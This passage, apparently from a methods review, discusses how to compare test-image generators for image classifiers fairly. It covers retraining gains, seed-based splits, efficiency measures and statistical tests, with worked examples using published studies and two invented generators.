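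Seed selection had a much larger effect than the coverage criterion. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about 84 points with Vekariya and colleagues' own strategy, 77 with DeepHunter's and 24 with TensorFuzz's. Training on the TensorFuzz images also cut clean accuracy by 42.77 points. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that images from many different seeds make better training data. This is plausible, since the TensorFuzz images came from only about 760 photographs for 100 classes, with no original data to balance them. But a strategy that uses more seeds also gives the classifier more training on the pictures in both evaluation sets, which would produce the same pattern.

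Splitting by seed would separate the two explanations. The tester sets aside, say, a fifth of the seeds before any fuzzing, trains on images from the rest, and evaluates on images from the reserved fifth. Splitting the generated images at random does not achieve this when seeds produce several images each. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) describes an evaluation that holds out a random 10% of each generated dataset. If a generator made ten images per seed, each held-out image would share its seed with nine others, and at least one of those would almost certainly be in the remaining 90%. With one image per seed, a random split is fine.

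### Clover on a common set

Wang and colleagues avoided shared seeds by generating their training images from the training set and their evaluation images from the test set. The evaluation set has 20,000 images made by two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the training loss and ε is the size of the change to each pixel value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps in the same way and keeps the result within a set distance of the original image.

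The classifiers were fine-tuned for up to 40 epochs on the original training data plus a suite of 1,000 to 6,000 images from Clover, ADAPT or RobOT, chosen as described earlier. The table shows the gains in percentage points for the five-hour runs, first with 1,000 images and then with 6,000.

| | ADAPT | RobOT | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 38.85 / 60.59 | 43.24 / 71.68 | 55.76 / 83.83 |
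| SVHN | 19.53 / 31.34 | 20.03 / 36.11 | 23.73 / 50.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.71 / 50.72 | 18.91 / 48.21 | 54.45 / 81.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.12 / 24.38 | 16.57 / 31.59 | 27.34 / 62.98 |
| Mean | 23.30 / 41.76 | 24.69 / 46.90 | 40.32 / 69.53 |

Clover had the highest gain in all 64 combinations of dataset, number of images and running time. Its reported mean gain was 67% to 129% above ADAPT's and 48% to 100% above RobOT's. The highest figures come from half-hour runs, in which the tools may not have supplied equal numbers of images. ADAPT made 350 Fashion-MNIST images in five minutes. At that rate, it would have made about 2,100 in half an hour, too few for a suite of 4,000. In the five-hour runs, every tool made more than 18,000 images per dataset, and Clover's mean gain was 67% to 73% above ADAPT's and 48% to 63% above RobOT's.

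Clean accuracy would have shown almost none of this, because all three tools changed it by less than one point on every dataset, and their results on any one dataset were within 0.3 points of each other.

### Does the common set favour gradient-based tools?

The test set probably favours Clover and RobOT over ADAPT, because they follow the gradient of the loss, as FGSM and PGD do, while ADAPT tries to stimulate particular neurons. This bias is a poor explanation for Clover's lead over RobOT, since both use the loss gradient. The set contains no fog or rotation, so it does not test whether any tool's images, including ADAPT's, help with those changes.

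Fine-tuning on images that resemble the evaluation set also does not guarantee a high gain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen FGSM and PGD images made from the training set, which raised its accuracy by 51.66 points. Fine-tuning on 6,000 Clover images raised it by 81.22 points.

The size of the changes may account for much of that difference. Clover could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, while the FGSM images for CIFAR-10 differ from their originals by at most 0.01. Training on larger changes may make a classifier robust to smaller ones. When Wang and colleagues lowered Clover's limit to 0.01, its gains fell by 46% to 51%. On CIFAR-10 with 6,000 images, that would leave a gain of 40 to 44 points.

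The evaluation images are also limited because FGSM and PGD targeted the original classifier, while an attacker would target the fine-tuned one. Wang and colleagues call their measure robust accuracy, but it measures how well the fine-tuned classifier handles a fixed set of old attacks and is little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

### Choosing images from a pool

Generators often produce far more images than a tester wants to train on, so the accuracy gain also depends on how the tester chooses among them. To isolate this effect, Wang and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same pools of images and compared the results with random choice.

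RobOT's selection rule, KM-ST, beat random selection in only 39 of 84 comparisons. Its average advantage on the four datasets ranged from −1.18 to 0.47 points, so sorting images by their loss had almost no benefit. DeepGini, which selects the images with the most uncertain predictions, did worse than random selection. Clover's rule, which spreads the selection across seeds, beat random selection in all 84 comparisons, with an average advantage of 3 to 7 points on each dataset.

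The main comparison used KM-ST to select ADAPT's and RobOT's images, which put both tools at a disadvantage. But when Wang and colleagues selected those tools' images with Clover's rule, the gain was only about five points larger than with random choice. With 6,000 images from five-hour runs, Clover led ADAPT by 28 points and RobOT by 23, so most of its lead must come from the images it generates.

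### When one kind of training does not repair another kind of failure

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether retraining on one tool's images also helps with another's. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared two gradient-based attacks, FGSM and PGD, with DeepHunter on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Retraining on FGSM and PGD images did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and it significantly reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). They also report that retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures found by FGSM and PGD. Both kinds of retraining significantly reduced clean accuracy (p = 0.002). These p-values are good evidence that the losses in accuracy were real, but they don't measure the size of the losses.

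One possible explanation is that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which FGSM and PGD cannot. Yang and colleagues checked this by limiting one version of DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels. Gradient-based training helped no more with these images than with rotated and blurred ones. They conclude that the two kinds of tool find different defects even when they use the same alterations. But the alterations are only loosely the same. A brightness change moves all the pixels together, while FGSM moves each one up or down separately, by at most 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so a classifier could easily learn to handle one and not the other.

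Yang and colleagues also compared training on images that raised neuron coverage with training on images that did not, and found no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures. Several p-values were just under 0.1, so a modest difference remains possible. By contrast, *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* reports larger gains from selecting training images using the network's internal activations than from using only its outputs. That experiment measured gains on held-out images from the same generated datasets, so the two results may not conflict.

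The pattern also appears among attacks that all make small changes. *mFI-PSO* (2020) fine-tuned six copies of a network, each on images from a different attack. Most copies did well on the attack they had trained on. A new round of the paper's own attack, mFI-PSO, then succeeded 45.51% of the time against the copy trained on mFI-PSO images, and 60.83% to 65.05% against the other five. This is a harder test than a fixed evaluation set because the attack could adapt to the fine-tuned networks.

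### A two-by-two table

Suppose a tester fine-tunes one copy of the digit classifier on images from the invented generator A and another copy on the same number of images from B. The tester then evaluates both copies on misclassified images that each generator makes from seeds neither copy has seen.

| | Gain on A's images | Gain on B's images |
|---|---|---|
| After training on A's images | 60 points | 3 points |
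| After training on B's images | 10 points | 40 points |

If each paper reported only the gain on its own generator's images, A would look better, with a gain of 60 against B's 40. B would look better if each reported only the gain on the other generator's images, where B gains 10 and A gains 3. Neither comparison shows which generator is more useful, because that depends on the failures the classifier will encounter in practice.

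Let *q* be the share of those failures that resemble A's images, with the rest resembling B's. The expected gains are then

training on A: 60*q* + 3(1 − *q*)

training on B: 10*q* + 40(1 − *q*)

Training on A's images is better than training on B's when *q* is above 37/87, or about 43%, and worse when *q* is below it.

A researcher who pools both generators' misclassified images into a common set unintentionally fixes *q*, the share of images that come from A. In the original example, A produced 300 misclassified images and B produced 120, so *q* is 71%. The gains on this pool are 44 points for A and 19 for B, and the gap is largely due to A contributing more images. If the pool has an equal number from each generator, the gains are 31.5 and 25 points.

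B's gain of 40 points on its own images may come partly from the classifier learning B's labelling mistakes. People confirmed the expected label for only 45 of B's 120 misclassified images. If the new images have the same mix and accuracy starts at zero, a gain of 40 points means the classifier now gives the expected label for 48 images in every 120. At least three of those 48 answers must match a label that people would not give, yet the score counts them as improvements.

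### Controls for a fair comparison

Guo and colleagues found that evaluation practices vary widely in coverage-guided testing and call for more standardised benchmarks. For retraining gains, besides a split by seed, a fair comparison needs these controls:

- Equal numbers of images. Clover's mean gain rises from 40 to 70 points between 1,000 and 6,000 images, so a tool that supplies more images can win on quantity alone.
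- Equal numbers of training steps. Adding images makes each epoch longer, and extra training can change accuracy by itself. *Fast and Useful* describes a good solution. One classifier trains on 1.28 million real images for 200 epochs, and another trains on those plus 1.28 million generated images for 100 epochs, so both receive the same number of weight updates.
- A baseline of random alterations. The tester applies the same fog, rotation or noise to the same seeds at random, without consulting the classifier. If these images produce the same gain, the generator's search was unnecessary. The ARGUS experiment used a different baseline, moving 1,000 ordinary images from the test set into the training set, and found no clear improvement. That makes it less likely that extra images alone explain ARGUS's gains, but random alterations might still have worked as well.
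- Standard adversarial training, which makes fresh attack images against the current classifier throughout training. Wang and colleagues leave this comparison to future work, so their results don't show whether a developer should use Clover instead. The comparison should include clean accuracy. When they replaced every training image with an altered one in this way, the CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy fell from 88.45% to 81.58%.
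- Checked labels. People should inspect a sample of both the training and the evaluation images, especially for tools such as SINVAD, whose images often change class.
- Several training runs. Two runs with the same images can end with different accuracies, because the order of the images and other details are random. Gains of a few tenths of a point mean little without the spread between runs.

Few studies will manage all of these for every pair of tools. The random baseline and the split by seed are probably the most valuable, because without them a large gain may be unrelated to how well the generator searches.

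### Why good tests can be poor training data

A test image is useful if it reveals something new about the classifier. Twenty images that expose twenty different faults would make an excellent test set, but they would have little influence among 50,000 training images. A classifier usually needs to train on many examples of a fault before it improves on new examples of it.

Finding more failures doesn't guarantee better training data. The variant of Clover that searches and selects by the Gini index produced more misclassified images than the original on all four datasets, including 214,958 against 144,247 on CIFAR-10. But fine-tuning on 6,000 of its CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy by 46 points, compared with 81 for the original. The Gini index favors images that leave the classifier undecided between two labels, which may be interesting tests but were much less useful for training in this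 experiment.

Even a generator built to make convincing pictures can produce poor training data. In *Fast and Useful*, a classifier trained on 500 real photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes reached 77.1% accuracy on real images. One trained only on pictures from FLUX.2-klein, a fast text-to-image model, reached 17.1%.

A poor test set can still be good training data. If generator A's 300 images all show the same fault, an engineer learns little from them, but the repetition could help the classifier correct that fault during training. Ordinary images that the classifier already gets right expose no failures, but including them in training helps preserve clean accuracy.

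Some failures are worth finding even if retraining cannot fix them. If a camera's resolution is too low to distinguish two traffic signs at a distance, more training images cannot restore the missing detail. Retraining would barely improve accuracy, but the engineer would learn from the test that the camera needs to be changed.

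## Cost and fair comparison

A generator that finds twice as many true failures as another is less efficient if it takes ten times as long. Researchers report efficiency much less often than failures. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, only 11 studies give the average time or number of iterations needed to generate an image, while 36 count misclassified images.

### Machine time and human time

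Seconds per image is the running time divided by the number of images. Classifier queries are the number of times the generator runs the classifier. Iterations to the first failure are the number of search rounds needed to find one, and each round may include many queries. Seeds per validated image is the number of seeds a tester uses for each misclassified image that people accept. Human checks per true failure is the number of judgments people make for each true failure they confirm.

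For the two invented generators, which ran for one hour and three hours, the costs are:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per generated image | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| True failures per hour | 270 / 1 = 270 | 45 / 3 = 15 |
| Seeds with a true failure per hour | 27 / 1 = 27 | 45 / 3 = 15 |
| Images checked per true failure | 300 / 270 = 1.1 | 120 / 45 = 2.7 |
| Images checked per seed with a true failure | 300 / 27 = 11.1 | 120 / 45 = 2.7 |

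A's lead shrinks from 18 times to 1.8 times when the tester counts seeds instead of images, and it disappears if the time people spend checking images counts too. If each check takes a minute, checking A's 300 images takes five hours and checking B's 120 takes two, so the whole test takes six hours with A and five with B. A yields 4.5 seeds with a true failure per hour, and B yields nine. B is ahead whenever a check takes more than about 13 seconds. But a tester who noticed that A's ten images from a seed are near-copies could check one per seed, which would raise A's yield to 18 such seeds per hour.

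Human checks can cost more than the search. Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzing runs produced 923,289 misclassified images on CIFAR-100. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take one person more than 2,500 hours, so the only practical option is to check a random sample. Survey participants in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* earned about $2 for 23 questions, or nine cents per question. At that price, with two assessors per image, confirming each true failure that Maryam and colleagues found on MNIST with large mutations would cost about $1.26 for the diffusion model and $0.40 for the GAN.

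### Iterations to the first failure

Maryam and colleagues measure efficiency by the average number of iterations needed to cause a misclassification. Their search stops after 250 iterations, and a seed that has produced no misclassification by then counts as 250 in the average. With small mutations on MNIST, most seeds reached this limit without a misclassification. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

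| | Seeds with a failure | Reported average | Average for seeds with a failure | All iterations per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4 of 99 | 245 | 136 | 6,074 |
| GAN | 8 of 99 | 242 | 152 | 2,995 |
| Diffusion model | 44 of 87 | 165 | 81 | 325 |

The VAE and the GAN have almost the same reported average, but the VAE needed twice as many iterations for each failure it found. The average also depends on the iteration limit. If the limit were 500 and the VAE found no more failures, its average would rise to 485. Dividing the total iterations by the number of failures gives a better idea of how many iterations a tester needs to find a failure.

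An iteration also takes much longer with some models than with others. Each iteration generates 25 images, and on MNIST the diffusion model took about 961 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for the VAE. The next table shows these times multiplied by the iteration counts for large mutations. It leaves out the classifier's running time and any time saved by generating several images at once.

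| | Iterations | Time per image | Generation time per seed | Generation time per true failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 27 | 961 ms | 11 minutes | 80 minutes |
| VAE | 63 | 0.27 ms | 0.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| GAN | 107 | 0.7 ms | 1.9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

The diffusion model needs the fewest iterations but takes the most time, by a factor of about a thousand. The VAE is also the fastest on pizza photographs, taking under two seconds per true failure, compared with about 12 minutes for the diffusion model. However, the classifier recognised only 25 of the VAE's 100 starting images as pizzas, so a tester who needs many different starting images may run short.

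### Who pays for training?

Generative models also need training. On MNIST, this took six minutes for the VAE, nine for the GAN and 405 for the diffusion model. On ImageNet, the GAN took 15 days and the diffusion model only 30 minutes, because Maryam and colleagues adapted the already trained Stable Diffusion to two classes. The GAN generates pizza images much faster than the diffusion model, but a tester would need nearly 2,000 true failures before that speed made up for the longer training.

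Training can also distort the seconds per image. Mzoughi and colleagues timed each tool on ten seeds:

| Seconds per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 2.15 | 46.34 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 0.178 | 0.974 | 743.35 |
| AdvGAN | 15.60 | 25.20 | 60 |
| SINVAD | 57.60 | 87.00 | 540 |

AdvGAN makes an image in a single pass, which should take a small fraction of a second for a 28-by-28 digit, so most of its 15.6 seconds per image is probably training time. For ten seeds, the total is 156 seconds. If the same training were spread over 1,000 seeds, it would add only about 0.16 seconds per image, and AdvGAN might be as fast as DeepFault.

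DeepFault generates images quickly on MNIST, but only 1% of them fooled the classifier, so it took about 18 seconds per misclassified image, slightly longer than AdvGAN. DeepHunter's 1,080 seconds per image on ImageNet could mean per generated image or per seed image. If it means per generated image, DeepHunter took 13 hours per misclassified image. If it means per seed, it took 53 minutes per seed with a failure.

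### Seconds, queries and arithmetic

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports three measures of the computing resources used per image, including the number of arithmetic operations (in trillions), which doesn't depend on the hardware.

| | Seconds | Queries | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, HyNeA | 94 | 25 | 858 |
| ImageNet, Mimicry | 109 | 2,498 | 3,739 |
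| ImageNet, GIFTbench | 206 | 700 | 7,387 |
| CelebA, HyNeA | 221 | 30 | 852 |
| CelebA, Mimicry | 52 | 2,673 | 199 |
| CelebA, GIFTbench | 1,217 | 1,796 | 18,963 |

On ImageNet, with the WideResNet-50 classifier, HyNeA used 1% as many queries as Mimicry but took 87% as long, because each HyNeA query includes a slow gradient calculation back through the diffusion model. On CelebA, Mimicry was four times as fast as HyNeA because its generative model was much smaller. But Mimicry changed the targeted attribute in only 1% of its images, so at 52 seconds per image, each success took about 87 minutes on average.

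A low query count is valuable when each query is slow or costs money, as with a classifier on a remote server. But HyNeA also needs gradients, and such a server usually returns only labels or probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested their tool, which looks for the settings of a generative model that most affect the classifier, with and without gradients. With gradients, the search took about six seconds per image. Without them, the tool had to try 9,088 settings one by one, which took 140 seconds and found settings that affected the classifier much less.

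### Seed use and running time in FuzzInsight

Vekariya and colleagues compared seed-selection methods and found that the share of seeds producing a failure ranged from 7% with TensorFuzz's method to 78% with their own. Running time hardly depended on the method, so finding the additional failure-producing seeds took almost no extra time. On CIFAR-100, with the fastest coverage criterion, their method found about 3,500 such seeds per hour, compared with about 360 for TensorFuzz's. Their limit of 100 mutations per seed doesn't need careful tuning, since limits from 50 to 250 changed this share by only about one percentage point.

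The choice of coverage criterion greatly affected running time. The fastest criterion, latent space class dispersion, took 128 minutes on average. It calculates one distance per image, between the image's last-layer activations and the average for its class. The slowest, k-multisection coverage, tracks 1,500 sections for every neuron and took an average of 52.5 hours. The choice of criterion made little difference to retraining gains, however.

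Vekariya and colleagues argue that faster hardware would shorten all the runs in proportion. The criteria would probably still rank the same by speed, but the ratios between their run times vary with the network. Neuron coverage took 1.6 times as long as the fastest criterion on the small MNIST network and 19 times as long on the CIFAR-100 network. The ratios would also change on hardware that speeds up the classifier more than the bookkeeping.

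### Comparing by seed

Images from the same seed tend to succeed or fail together, so testers should calculate the success rate for each seed and treat those rates as the data. Generator A's per-image success rate is 30%. Its 95% margin of error is 2.8 points if its 1,000 images are treated as independent, but 9 points if the rates for its 100 seeds are used instead. For generator B, the same change reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.5 points, because its successes are spread across seeds more evenly than they would be by chance.

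Testers should also give every generator the same seed images and repeat the runs. Repeating a run on the same images shows how much the search results vary by chance, while using new images shows how much the results depend on the images chosen. Mzoughi and colleagues used ten separate groups of 100 seed images, so their results combine both sources of variation. The HyNeA study repeated its experiment with six different seeds for its random number generator and found no significant difference in running time or image similarity, but it did not do this for the other tools.

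A fair comparison also requires tuning the tools equally. The HyNeA study tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and some took up to 20 minutes per image. The 94 seconds in the table comes from a setting chosen after that search. Mzoughi and colleagues left all their tools at the default settings, which treats the tools alike but may favour those whose defaults happen to suit the dataset.

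### An interval for 12 true failures from 87 seeds

With large mutations on MNIST, the diffusion model of Maryam and colleagues produced 12 true failures from 87 seeds, or 13.8%. Each seed yielded at most one image, so the 87 results can count as independent. The Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.138, n = 87 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval for the diffusion model is (0.160 ± 0.076) / 1.044, or 8% to 23%. The same formula gives 28% to 46% for the VAE and 33% to 52% for the GAN. The diffusion model is clearly behind the other two, whose intervals overlap heavily.

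Given this uncertainty, the diffusion model takes between about 50 minutes and two and a quarter hours to produce a true failure, at 11 minutes per seed. This interval covers only random variation in the seeds and the search, not mistakes by the assessors or how the result might change with another classifier.

### What three statistical tests answer

Fisher's exact test compares two counts of yes-or-no results. It calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both generators had the same underlying rate. For the diffusion model and the GAN (12 of 87 and 42 of 99), the probability is below 0.0001. For the GAN and the VAE (42 of 99 and 36 of 99), it is about 0.47, so the difference could easily be chance.

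Fisher's test treats the two sets of seeds as unrelated. When both generators use the same seeds, as A and B do, McNemar's test is a better choice because it uses only the seeds where exactly one generator succeeds. A has 27 seeds with a true failure and B has 45. If A's 27 are all among B's 45, only B succeeds on 18 seeds and only A succeeds on none, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. If the two groups don't overlap, only B succeeds on 45 seeds and only A on 27, and the probability of a gap at least that large by chance is just under 0.05.

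The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired measurements, such as running times. It ranks the differences by size and tests whether they tend to be in one direction. Because it uses ranks, a few extremely slow runs cannot dominate the result. With ten pairs, such as ten groups of seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. Mzoughi and colleagues compare four tools on three datasets, which gives 18 pairwise comparisons per score. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one of those would look significant even if all the tools were equally good.

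A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the probability that a random result from the first generator beats a random result from the second, with ties counting half:

Â₁₂ = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

A value of 0.5 means that neither tool tends to win. For true failures per seed, a random seed from A beats one from B 27% of the time and ties 40% of the time, so the effect size is 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47. This slightly favours B, even though A has six times as many true failures, because all of A's failures come from a minority of seeds. The measure also ignores the size of each win. If one tool scored two points higher than another in every group of seeds, and the groups hardly varied, the effect size could be 1. Papers should report the effect size alongside the difference in the original units.

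### Do rankings carry over?

Most evidence about generators comes from a few old benchmarks. Of the 89 studies in the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 use MNIST, 48 use CIFAR-10 and 25 use ImageNet. The most common classifiers are LeNet (50 studies), VGG (44) and ResNet (41), all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Few studies test transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Vekariya and colleagues still used LeNet-5 and VGG-16 in 2026. Their "spatial transformer networks" are convolutional networks that learn to straighten the image, not transformers of the kind described above.

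Rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings on other datasets. In the comparison by Mzoughi and colleagues, DeepFault has the lowest per-seed success rate on MNIST and the highest on CIFAR-10. SINVAD's ImageNet images were invalid, but the other three tools rank in reverse order on ImageNet and MNIST by this measure. The order by running time also changes, with a rank correlation of −0.6 between MNIST and ImageNet. Mzoughi and colleagues changed the classifier along with the dataset, so either or both could explain these differences.

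Maryam and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the dataset from that of the classifier, because they used the same VGG design for SVHN and CIFAR-10. With large mutations, the GAN produced the most true failures on SVHN, and the diffusion model produced the most on CIFAR-10. The dataset can therefore change the generators' ranking even when the classifier's design stays the same.

The HyNeA study did the opposite and tested three classifiers on ImageNet, including ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. The average seconds per image were:

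| | WideResNet-50 | EfficientNetV2-M | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 94 | 98 | 64 |
| Mimicry | 109 | 110 | 121 |
| GIFTbench | 206 | 190 | 213 |

The order by time is the same in every column, and so is the order by similarity to the original image. This is encouraging, but HyNeA's times vary so much that it is clearly faster than Mimicry only on the transformer, ViT-L/16. If each average covers 100 images, the 95% interval for the difference is 43 to 70 seconds faster on ViT-L/16, and 34 seconds faster to 6 seconds slower on WideResNet-50. GIFTbench's times are even less certain because it supports only two of the ten classes.

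The choice of classifier could change how generators rank. Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on the same task, detecting glasses in portraits, and both were more than 99% accurate. They found that the ResNet50 tended to rely on local cues, such as other facial features that often accompany glasses, while the transformer tended to rely on global ones, such as the surroundings. A generator that alters small details might therefore do better against the ResNet50, and one that changes the lighting might do better against the transformer. The difference may come from training rather than network design, since the researchers retrained all of the ResNet50 but only the last layers of the transformer.

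Someone testing a particular classifier will probably learn more from a short trial on it than from any published ranking. HyNeA takes 94 seconds per image, so it would process 100 seeds in under three hours. A trial of that size would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two generators in the share of seeds with a true failure, but not a difference of five.
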